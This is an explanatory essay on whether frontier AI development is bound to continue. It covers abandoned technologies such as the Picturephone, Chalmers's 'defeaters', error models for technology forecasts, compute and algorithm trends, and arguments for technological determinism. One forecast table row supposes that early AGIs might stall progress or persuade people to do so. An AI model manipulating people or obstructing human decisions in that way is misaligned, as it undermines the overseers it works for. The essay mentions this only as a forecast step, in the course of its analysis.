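# Is AI development bound to continue? Abandoned technologies and the argument from broad usefulness

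## What is being claimed when AI progress is called inevitable?

Many people who build artificial intelligence (AI), and many who fear it, expect its progress to continue whatever anyone decides. Critics point out that societies have abandoned, delayed or scaled back other technologies that once looked promising, including human spaceflight beyond Earth orbit and several classes of weapon. The usual reply is that AI is useful in almost every field, and that nobody gives up such a broadly useful tool.

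In 2025 an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own through software, placed in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. That result looks modest by December 2026, when the strongest models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. More than a billion people use AI. Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. A society that gave it up would keep its existing models but stop building stronger ones.

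### Four claims in one word

In 2019 Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, told the *New York Times* that "technology happens because it is possible". The newsletter Obsolete quotes the remark in an essay arguing against the inevitability of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks.

A sentence like Altman's can contain at least four claims. The first is that people will eventually reach some capability. The second is that they will reach it soon, or by a stated date. The third is that the capability will take a particular form, such as machines that replace workers rather than only assist them. The fourth is that it will come into wide use. Each of the last three implies the first, but the first implies none of them. The first is also the hardest to refute, because it sets no date by which the capability must arrive.

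Writers on AI differ in how many of the four claims they accept. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the modern debate to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge. In 1983, Vinge was more confident that machines would transform humanity than about how they would do it, and he thought the technical route unimportant. He was claiming that the technology would eventually arrive, and he left its form open. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) goes much further, arguing that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same way whatever it chooses.

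Video calling shows how much the four claims can differ. AT&T, the American telephone company, exhibited its Picturephone at the New York World's Fair in 1964. That July, Scientific American's *First Picturephone Requires an Enormous Pocket* (1964) predicted that people in New York, Chicago and Washington would be able to see one another by telephone within the month. *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist* (Young, 2020) recounts that the first commercial service opened in Pittsburgh on June 30, 1970, with a call between the mayor and the chairman of the aluminium company Alcoa, who sat about a block apart.

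Anyone who predicted in 1964 that video calls would become routine was right, as FaceTime, Skype and Zoom had made them so by 2020. But AT&T was wrong about how soon people would adopt its Picturephone. Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* reports that company officials predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975 and a million by 1980. AT&T gave up marketing the service nationally in 1973. It was also wrong about the form video calling would take. The Picturephone was a dedicated set that needed three pairs of wires to the exchange and an amplifier every mile, whereas the later services run as software on phones and computers that people own anyway. Early use was limited too, with 33 Picturephones in Pittsburgh a year after the launch.

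AT&T had spent $500 million developing the Picturephone. NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone* reports the conclusion of Michael Noll, a former AT&T manager who studied the failure for years, that it had "little to do with either technology or cost". Most people were satisfied with voice calls, and few wanted to be seen. In 1992 Noll still found no sign of widespread demand for video, and Invention & Technology judged video calls a niche product at best, even when the internet could already carry video. So the people who dismissed video calls after the Picturephone failed were wrong about demand too.

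### How a technology can fail to arrive

An expected technology may be impossible. It may be possible, but nobody is willing to pay for it, as happened with the Picturephone. People who could build it and would gain from it may deliberately hold back. A war or other disaster may also interrupt the work.

These failures support different forecasts. An impossible technology will never be built. A missing market lasts until costs fall or tastes change. Deliberate restraint lasts only as long as those holding back remain willing to do so and nobody else goes ahead. After a disaster, work can resume once the survivors have rebuilt what it needs.

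Restraint is a decision not to develop or use a technology that the decision-maker could pursue and has reason to want. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas restricts the word to decisions to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from deployment. The research group AI Impacts studies a still narrower class in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which includes a case only if an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology and passed it up out of concern about harms that would not directly affect that actor. A drug company that shelves a profitable compound for fear of lawsuits shows restraint in the general sense, but the project would exclude it because lawsuits would directly harm the company.

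Abandonment is broader than restraint. It is the end of serious effort on a technology for any reason, including cost, loss of interest or a ban. AT&T abandoned the Picturephone because it could not sell it, not out of restraint. In a slowdown, progress continues, but more slowly than it otherwise would. Advocates of slowing AI often mean more than that. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) also includes moving effort away from dangerous lines of research and halting some kinds of work until researchers can be confident that the work is safe.

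### Chalmers's conditional forecast

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, wrote the possibility of failure into the forecast itself. In his argument "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

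1. Absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.
2. Absent defeaters, AI+ will follow soon after AI.
3. Absent defeaters, AI++ will follow soon after AI+.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

To be cautious, Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. For the first premise, he argues that the brain is a machine that people will be able to emulate, and that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, deliberate design should produce it faster. For the second, he argues that people tend to improve software once it exists, so a learning method that yields AI will probably yield something better after further work. The third goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines could design one better than itself. Chalmers measures intelligence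 purely by behaviour, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whatever went on inside it. This lets him set aside some philosophers' objection that a machine might behave intelligently and yet understand nothing.

A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, "from manifesting their capacities to create intelligent systems". Chalmers sorts obstacles into three groups: structural, correlation and manifestation. Defeaters make up the manifestation group and are either situational or motivational.

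| Obstacle | What goes wrong | Chalmers's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | No mental ability feeds on itself, so that gains in it bring matching gains in the power to create systems with more of it | Human intelligence is near the upper limit; people cannot create anything more intelligent than themselves; each gain is smaller than the last |
| Correlation | Such an ability exists but does not bring other important abilities with it | Programming skill soars while skill at scientific or social problems does not |
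| Manifestation: situational defeater | The capacity exists but circumstances are unfavourable | Disasters; limits on energy, money and other resources |
| Manifestation: motivational defeater | The capacity exists but the motive is missing, or a contrary motive wins | Disinclination; active prevention by legal, financial or military means |

Chalmers notes that the line is blurry between circumstances that block a capacity and circumstances that mean nobody ever had it. The line between circumstances and disinclination can also be unclear. He counts limited financial resources as a circumstance, but investors who stop paying because they have lost interest look more like a case of disinclination.

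Chalmers did not define a defeater as whatever would prevent superintelligence, because that would have made his conclusion close to trivial. Even so, somebody who accepts all three premises can expect AI research to stop next year, as long as they expect people to stop it. Chalmers says that facts about AI alone cannot rule this out, and that its likelihood has to be argued on other grounds. He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, though it was far from obvious to him that there would be any. Prinz (2013), replying to him, called superintelligence "likely, but not quite inevitable" and likewise said that the forecast is only as strong as the case against defeaters.

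Fisher and Severini would class this as a weak version of the belief that AI will transform society, one that treats the outcome as probable and states its conditions. The strong version treats the outcome as certain. They argue that it carries a formidable burden of proof because it needs firm answers on whether non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead anyone can forecast technology, and how technology progresses in the long run. They think none of these answers can be proved scientifically. That is fairer for the last two questions than for the first, where it is too sweeping, at least if we measure intelligence by behaviour as Chalmers does, because we can test what machines can do.

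If people's motives are what is most likely to stop AI development, then beliefs about inevitability affect the outcome. Chalmers once asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might try to prevent human-level AI because of its dangers. The consensus was that it would not, since prevention at home would only raise the chance that a foreign power got there first. Fisher and Severini find the same pressure wherever people believe that transformative AI is coming, because each then has a reason to want to be first. In *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, similarly complains that talk of AI's momentum makes its present course appear inevitable and so harder to contest. None of this proves the belief in inevitability false, but it does make the belief's popularity poor evidence for it, because a widely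 held belief of this kind helps to bring about what it predicts.

### The two arguments, premise by premise

What history can add is evidence about defeaters, above all about how often people who could have built something chose not to. The historical argument has this form:

1. Societies have dropped technologies that looked promising.
2. Other technologies have not followed the path that people expected of them.
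3. AI is not exempt from whatever caused this.
4. So nothing guarantees the pace of AI's progress.

On Verfassungsblog, Maas lists many possible examples for the first premise, from weather weapons and nuclear-powered aircraft to a Soviet internet, and adds that many people at the time thought such technologies were inevitable. Whether each example supports the premise depends on why the technology ended, since a machine that could never have worked was not a promising technology that people abandoned. The same question applies to the powerful weapons that states never built and the valuable civilian technologies that societies hold back. The second premise depends on why human spaceflight left the path expected after Apollo, and more generally on how far ahead anyone can forecast technical progress and whether technologies follow a fixed path at all.

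The third premise is the most open to challenge. Maas, who wants readers to take restraint seriously, lists features that seem to have helped restraint in the past: a long wait for an uncertain payoff with nothing profitable to sell in the meantime, control by a single institution, and public aversion. He finds these features absent or weaker in AI. But AI research has lost support before. The reasons for those losses test the premise, as do the things that could slow or stop AI development now.

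One sound case of a society dropping a promising technology would be enough to show that promise alone does not guarantee progress. Showing that AI will probably slow down would take much more evidence, including some idea of how many promising technologies societies did not drop, which a list of dropped ones cannot provide.

The reply accepts most of the history and disputes its relevance:

1. The technologies that societies dropped had narrow uses or good substitutes.
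2. AI has wide uses and no good substitute.
3. So societies will not drop AI.

A substitute is another way to get much the same benefit at a similar cost. In economics, the more exact term for a widely used technology is a general-purpose technology, which many industries use, which keeps improving, and which prompts further inventions in the fields that use it. The economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg set out these three features in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* and give the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors as likely examples. By the third feature, they mean that when the technology improves, research and development in the industries that use it becomes more productive. The similar phrase "general-purpose AI" describes a model's abilities rather than its place in the economy. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*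 explains that it means a model that can perform a wide range of tasks.

The reply's first premise is that every abandoned technology was narrow or easy to replace. The cases that bear on the historical argument also test this premise, and a single abandoned technology that was both broadly useful and irreplaceable would refute it. The second premise and the inference to the conclusion both depend on whether broad usefulness protects a technology from abandonment. Even if every technology abandoned so far had narrow uses or good substitutes, that would not show that broad usefulness kept the others in use or will do so for the next one. Barnett and colleagues defend the strongest form of the reply, that bans can delay a broadly useful and irreplaceable technology but never prevent it.

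The historical argument is that nothing guarantees AI's pace, and the reply is that nobody will abandon AI. Both could be true, even if progress slowed for a long time. The two sides may also mean different things by AI. Usefulness in every field is a good reason to keep running existing models, but a weaker reason to expect a more expensive successor, because that depends on what the new model would add and who would pay for it. Companies could keep selling today's systems for decades after anyone last seriously tried to build a stronger one.

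## How far ahead can technological progress be forecast?

People who expect AI to keep improving at its present pace are extending a trend. Forecasters have done the same for solar panels, memory chips and dozens of other products, and researchers have checked the results. Trends are fairly good guides, but almost all the evidence comes from technologies that people kept making.

### Two laws of falling cost

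In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making one more unit of a product falls as a power of the number already made:

c(x) = c(1) × x^(−b)

Here x is cumulative output, c(x) is the unit cost at that output, c(1) is the cost of the first unit, and b is a positive number that measures how fast the unit cost falls as cumulative output grows. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, a doubling cuts the cost by about 20%, whether output goes from a thousand to two thousand or from one million to two million. Economists call this regular fall an experience curve.

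Moore's law uses the calendar instead. Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In the general version that forecasters apply to other technologies, cost changes by a constant proportion each year:

p(t) = p(0) × e^(μt)

p(t) is the cost in year t, p(0) is the starting cost, and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when the technology is getting cheaper.

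The two laws coincide whenever output grows steadily. If cumulative output rises at a rate g a year, Wright's law implies that cost falls at a rate b × g a year, which is Moore's law. This makes them hard to tell apart in practice, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law gave only slightly better forecasts. If production stops, however, Wright's law implies that the cost stays where it is, while Moore's law, taken literally, implies that it keeps falling. Nobody believes the latter, so anyone who forecasts with Moore's law is assuming that production will continue.

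### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gave Moore's law proper error bars. They work with the logarithm of cost, y, and suppose that it moves each year by an average step plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

This model is a random walk with drift, where the drift μ is the average step. The shock n(t) has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of K, so a larger K means more erratic progress. Earlier researchers had usually fitted a fixed line to the data, which treats a bad year as a temporary departure from the line. In a random walk, each year starts from where the last one ended, so the effects of shocks accumulate.

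To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond estimate the drift from the last m yearly changes and extend it from today's cost. The forecast can then miss because the estimated drift is wrong, or because new shocks arrive. Their formula for the average squared error combines the two:

Ξ(τ) = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

- Ξ(τ) is the average squared error at a horizon of τ years, divided by the technology's estimated K². The division puts steady and erratic technologies on one scale.
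- The term τ comes from the shocks that accumulate between now and the forecast date. It would remain even if the forecaster knew the true drift.
- The term τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated drift, which does more damage the further it is extended and less the more data there are.
- The factor (m − 1)/(m − 3) allows for having to estimate K as well. It is 2 when m is 5 and approaches 1 as m grows.

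The square root of Ξ gives the size of a typical error in multiples of K:

| Years ahead (τ) | Typical error with 5 yearly changes | Typical error with 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 K | 1.1 K |
| 5 | 4.5 K | 2.8 K |
| 10 | 7.7 K | 4.3 K |
| 20 | 14.1 K | 7.2 K |

For solar panels, K is about 0.15. By this formula, a twenty-year forecast based on 16 yearly changes would typically be too high or too low by a factor of about three. If the forecast were based on five yearly changes, the typical error would be a factor of about eight.

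Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on past data. From a given date, they used only the previous six years of prices to forecast each later year, up to twenty years ahead. They made 6,391 such forecasts for 53 technologies, including transistors, polystyrene, Japanese beer and DNA sequencing. Errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This seems to be because good and bad years tend to come in runs. When they added this tendency to the model, it matched the errors well. Beyond eleven years, there was some evidence that progress was slightly slower than forecast.

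They then applied the corrected model to solar panels, which had fallen in price by about 10% a year since 1980 and stood at $0.82 per watt in 2013. Extending that rate to 2030 gives a price of about $0.15 per watt in 2013 dollars, with a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. This kind of forecast is useful because it gives planners both the likely price and the chance of being badly wrong.

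The sample makes the method look better than it is, however. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall. One of these was nuclear electricity, whose cost in the United States roughly doubled or tripled over the period they examined. For decades, expert forecasts of that cost were too low by a factor of about three. A forecaster in 1960 could not have known which technologies to leave out. Abandoned products are even rarer in such data, because a price series lasts only as long as somebody sells the product. AT&T's Picturephone, for example, could have provided at most a few years of prices.

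### What happened to long-range predictions

Most predictions about technology are expert judgements about whether something will exist rather than what it will cost. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the year 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to score the list. According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), each expert rated every item from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking). An item counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% of the items met that standard.

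Albright reports that about 80% of the predictions about computing and communication were correct, against 50% or less in each of the other eight fields. The best-rated predictions included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright argues that computing did better because its steady improvement and falling costs were already visible by 1967, and because cheaper computing let more people contribute innovations, which kept the trend going.

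Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser considers the more charitable reading that they meant only that each item had a good chance. He rejects it because they gave a separate list of 25 "less likely" items with odds of up to five to one in favour, or about 83%, so they must have thought the items on the main list were likelier than that. He adds that many items were vague, and that nobody asked other experts in 1967 for a comparison, so it is hard to say how much skill even the correct predictions took.

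Military predictions scored much better in one study. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 statements about ground warfare technology in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with at least four scoring each statement. The average was 0.76. Predictions about information technology again did best. Statements about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

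The high score partly reflects how the forecasts were judged. A technology counted if any advanced country had tested a complete working system, offered it for sale or used it experimentally, so a weapon that no army adopted could still count as a success. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they also did not count important technologies the forecasters failed to foresee.

They contrast their result of 76% with that of Fye and colleagues, who found in 2013 that only 14% of technology forecasts more than ten years ahead succeeded. In that study, a forecast succeeded only if its date was roughly right, so a prediction made in 1990 for 2010 passed only if the event came between 2004 and 2016. Because the two tests measure different things, the gap between their results suggests that experts are much better at predicting what will become possible than when. A sound argument that AI can achieve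 some capability therefore gives little support to a forecast that it will do so in a particular year.

None of these scores distinguishes between the reasons predictions failed. In 1967, nobody knew how to make people hibernate, but governments already had nuclear explosives. The predictions about hibernation and nuclear explosives both count as wrong.

### Why inventors misjudge uses

Even after an invention works, its uses can be hard to foresee. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, the economic historian Rosenberg recounts that patent lawyers at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, at first saw no reason to patent the laser, because light waves had never mattered to telephony. Lasers later carried telephone calls through optical fibre. Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to carry private messages between two points for steamship companies, newspapers and navies, and did not think of broadcasting.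 Alexander Graham Bell titled his telephone patent "Improvements in Telegraphy", and Western Union, the telegraph company, turned down the chance to buy it for $100,000.

Rosenberg gives several reasons for such mistakes. New technologies usually start out crude, and their value depends on decades of later improvement. Around 1950 the prevailing view was that a few computers would satisfy the whole world's demand. That was reasonable if a computer meant a machine that filled a huge room and needed 18,000 vacuum tubes to work at once, but people failed to foresee how small, cheap and reliable computers would become. Some inventions also depend on others to be useful. The laser was of no particular use for telephone calls until optical fibre existed, so the lawyers would have had to foresee both technologies and their combination. And some inventions, including the laser, replaced nothing,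 so forecasters had no obvious market to look at.

Rosenberg calls his evidence anecdotal, and because he chose inventions that turned out to matter, his cases show people expecting too little. Kahn and Wiener's list shows how often people expect too much. Rosenberg's cases still weaken one part of the reply to the historical argument, the claim that the technologies societies dropped had narrow uses. When the transistor became public, the *New York Times* gave it a few lines in a column of radio news and suggested that it might improve hearing aids. If Bell Labs had dropped it then, the transistor would now look like a technology with narrow uses and little demand.

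### Trend forecasts assume continued effort

Kott and Perconti had to simplify forecasts before they could score them. Where a forecaster had written that a technology might be available by 2020 if research in some area went well, they changed it to say that the technology would be available by then. People do much the same when they repeat a trend forecast. For example, a forecast might say that the cost of solar panels will probably fall by a certain amount if firms keep making and improving them, and people leave out the condition when they repeat it.

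A conditional forecast depends on an assumption, in this case that people keep funding and working on the technology. Suppose there is a 90% chance that serious work will continue for the next ten years, and an 80% chance that it will succeed in that time if it does continue. If nobody can succeed without that work, the overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. The remaining 28% is made up of a 10% chance that the work stops and an 18% chance that it continues without success.

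Past trends are evidence for the 80%, but they provide very little evidence for the 90% chance that effort lasts ten years, because every year in a cost series is a year in which somebody was still producing. Evidence for the 90% has to come from budgets, politics, profits and the history of similar projects. The risk that effort ends also matters more over longer periods. A 90% chance of lasting ten years corresponds to a risk of about 1% a year, and if that risk stays constant, the chance of lasting thirty years is only 73%.

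Continued effort may not be enough either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which found that steady progress needed ever more research because each improvement was harder to find than the last. A forecaster who extends the trend in chips therefore assumes that spending on chip research will keep growing, since progress would slow if it stayed level.

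Chalmers's phrase "absent defeaters" makes the same reservation for AI, but he put no number on it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, did. They wrote the essay for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, which asked about AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They split the forecast into ten steps and estimated the chance of each by 2043, given that the earlier ones had succeeded:

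| Step | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% |
| Chip and power production grow enough | 46% |
| Humans do not deliberately stall progress | 70% |
| Early AGIs do not stall it or persuade people to | 90% |
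| No war derails it | 70% |
| No pandemic derails it | 90% |
| No depression derails it | 95% |

The product of these probabilities is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders guessed that there was a 70% chance that human restraint would not stall AI. They weighed AI's benefits for the economy and people's lives against cases such as biological weapons, human cloning and nuclear power, which people had invented but never deployed, or never deployed to their potential. They expected pressure for regulation to rise sharply once people saw AGI coming. The remaining 30% covers delay as well as abandonment, since a delay of a few years could be enough to miss the tight 2043 deadline.

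Restraint hardly affects their total. Ruling out deliberate stalling, which accounts for two of the steps, would raise it only from 0.4% to about 0.6%. Ruling out war, pandemics and depression as well would bring it to about 1.1%. The total is low because of the five technical steps.

The estimates for those steps look too pessimistic in December 2026. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that no one knew how to build the algorithms, though they called progress promising. AI's recent results in mathematics and software make that step seem more likely. Epoch AI, a research group that measures the growth of AI, reports in its *Trends in AI* dashboard that the best score on its index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without such training had gained 6 points a year. Allyn-Feuer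 and Sanders also expected hardware to become at most about 100 times more cost-efficient in 15 years. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate it would grow about 400-fold over 15 years, though this projection relies on only three years of uneven gains.

An estimate below 1% is now hard to defend. But the essay set a very high standard, which included cheap robots and AI that can do almost all human work, and 2043 is still sixteen years away. Faster technical progress also does not raise the 70% estimate. By the essay's reasoning, the real test of restraint will come when people can see AGI approaching. The fact that no government has yet halted frontier AI is therefore weak evidence about what governments will do then.

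### If the hardware stopped growing

Effort on AI has several parts, and one can stop while others continue. Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, can grow because companies buy more and better chips. Algorithms can improve so that the same result takes less compute. Take two illustrative values, a 2.5-fold yearly growth in hardware and a 3-fold yearly improvement in algorithms. Together they multiply what developers can achieve by 7.5 each year. A thousandfold gain then takes

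ln 1000 / ln 7.5 ≈ 3.4 years.

If the hardware is frozen and algorithms improve as before, it takes

ln 1000 / ln 3 ≈ 6.3 years.

The 3-fold figure is based on Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, which estimates that the cost of developing a model falls by about that factor each year. By this arithmetic, if hardware growth stopped completely, the wait would be less than twice as long.

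That is probably too optimistic, because the two kinds of progress are not independent. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the period's innovations from a small model, one at a time and in combination, and measured how much more compute it needed. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a 10-fold gain, and others, which they assessed from published work, accounted for less than a further 10-fold gain.

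Most of the missing gain seemed to depend on scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 8 times less compute than the older design it replaced to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the move to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Both changes help more as compute grows. On this account, part of the apparent yearly progress in algorithms comes from growing compute, which makes ideas that developers already had more useful. With hardware frozen, that part would stop. If algorithms then improved 1.5-fold a year (again an illustrative value) instead of 3-fold, the thousandfold gain would take 17 years.

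The experiments used very small models, so the results for large ones are extrapolations. There is also contrary evidence from Cunningham and colleagues, who report that better algorithms reduced the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year for a fixed and now modest target, so much of the progress does help small systems. But the researchers who found those improvements had more compute for experiments every year, and nobody knows how many they would have found without that increase.

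AI could speed up its own progress, even with no growth in compute or human labour, if it made AI research productive enough. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Since coding agents appeared, the figure has been about 9%, and it has been rising. If it passed the threshold, freezing the hardware would slow AI much less than the examples above suggest. For now, the trend still depends partly on continued growth in compute.

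That growth has already slowed once without anyone deciding to stop. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You (Epoch AI, *Data Insights*, October 2026), reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chip, and growth slowed once the rush passed. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips. Extending the 2023 trend would have given a badly wrong forecast within a year or two, even though the industry was still buying more chips than ever. In the worked example, hardware growth of 6-fold a year would bring the thousandfold gain in 2.4 years instead of 3.4.

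Forecasters now extend the newer rate. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, reported in August 2026 that the world had about 20 million AI chips in data centres and would have about 200 million by the end of 2028 if the number kept doubling every nine months. If doubling took a year instead, there would be about 100 million. Growth could slow that much without a ban. In spring 2026, the Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reported that makers of chips and other equipment had invested too little to keep up with demand.

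The slower growth in chip sales has not yet held back the largest training runs, whose compute has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Leading companies can grow faster than the industry for a time by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025. But if training compute grows 5-fold a year while the world's supply grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of that supply doubles every year. A share of 1% would reach 100% in under seven years, so growth in training compute would have to slow towards the pace of chip production well before then.

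## Do technologies follow a fixed path?

A forecast that extends a trend assumes that somebody will keep doing the work. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic, largely regardless of what people choose. If it were true, that assumption would be safe, because when one company or government dropped a line of research, another would take it up.

### The case for a fixed path

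Barnett and colleagues defend an unusually strong form of this view. They founded Mechanize, a company that sells training environments, which are simulated tasks on which AI models practise, with the aim of automating people's jobs. Their essay ends by inviting engineers to apply for work there, so they have a commercial reason to want readers to agree. Their argument has four steps:

1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could build a telescope before people had learned to grind lenses. The result is a technology tree, a branching order in which each invention needs others before it.
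2. Once an invention's prerequisites exist, somebody soon makes it, and often several people do so independently.
3. Societies with no contact with one another arrive at the same basic technologies, which suggests that a problem often has only one efficient solution.
4. So people's choices can delay this sequence of inventions but cannot change it much.

The second step rests on cases of simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process smelters still use to make aluminium, which is to dissolve aluminium oxide in the molten mineral cryolite and pass a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly first ran his jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April. On February 14, 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones.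 The patent office recorded Bell's as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth.

Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who called independent multiple discovery in science "in principle the dominant pattern rather than a subsidiary one". Merton thought that discoveries made by only one person were the ones that needed a special explanation. Barnett and colleagues think AI systems also appear soon after they become possible. They infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

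For the third step, they compare the Aztecs with the Spanish, whose civilisations had developed separately for over 10,000 years by the time Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519. Both had irrigated fields, street grids around public plazas, the concept of zero, currency, tax officials and standing armies. Similarly, vertebrates and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, separately evolved eyes with a lens, an iris and a retina.

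Barnett and colleagues argue both that AI will arrive and that it will take a particular form. A vacuum cleaner needs a person in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They conclude that somebody will build AI that replaces workers, because it will outcompete AI that assists them.

Other writers make weaker claims. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, also points to parallel inventions, but he argues in *The Inevitable* (2016) that only broad kinds of technology, such as the telephone, are bound to appear, and not 
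specific products such as the iPhone. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Bostrom (2009) put forward the technological completion conjecture, which holds that people will eventually obtain every capability that physics allows, "provided that scientific and technological development efforts do not cease" (EA Forum, *Technological completion conjecture*). The conjecture sets no date or order for these capabilities. It also assumes the continued effort that sceptics about AI progress question, so it cannot be used against them.

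### A ripe idea still needs a sponsor

The first step of the argument is true but proves little, because a technology tree limits what people can invent next without determining which of the available branches they will pursue. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Drago remarks that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. He too has a stake in the dispute, since he co-founded the start-up Workshop Labs and wants developers to build AI that helps people with their work.

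Simultaneous invention shows that the parts existed and that more than one person saw a reason to combine them, but not that anyone will pay to develop the result. Whittle patented his jet engine in 1930, but Britain's Air Ministry took little interest, and the patent lapsed in 1935 because nobody paid the £5 renewal fee. Private investors began backing him in 1936, and a British jet aircraft first flew in 1941. Von Ohain had the support of the aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel, and his engine flew in 1939.

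In one respect this history favours determinism. The Air Ministry's indifference could not keep the jet engine out of the world, because Germany had a willing sponsor. The more independent sponsors there are, the less any one refusal matters. Suppose that each of 20 groups has a 10% chance of achieving something within a decade, and that their chances are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

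1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%.

If two groups each have an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19%. Hall made his discovery in a woodshed at his family's home, and thousands of people could have afforded to do the same. Few organisations can pay to develop a frontier AI model. Their chances of success are also linked, because they buy similar chips, rely on the same investors' confidence and may face the same laws.

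Lists of simultaneous inventions also leave out most failures. If two engineers independently had a good idea in 1900 and neither found a backer, historians are unlikely to know about either. We therefore cannot tell from the lists how often workable ideas were never developed.

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at the AI company Google DeepMind, gives a better reason to expect AI breakthroughs to arrive roughly on time. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, he pointed out that researchers knew how to train neural networks long before computing was cheap enough for the method to have much effect. If they had missed the idea, someone would probably have found it before long, because falling costs would have let any doctoral student experiment with neural networks. A breakthrough should therefore come between the time when the computing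 it needs becomes affordable and the time when that computing is so cheap that somebody is almost sure to stumble on the idea.

This argument works well for ideas that people can test cheaply, but less well for the largest models, which remain expensive because developers keep making them larger. It also assumes that chips keep getting cheaper, which itself takes heavy investment.

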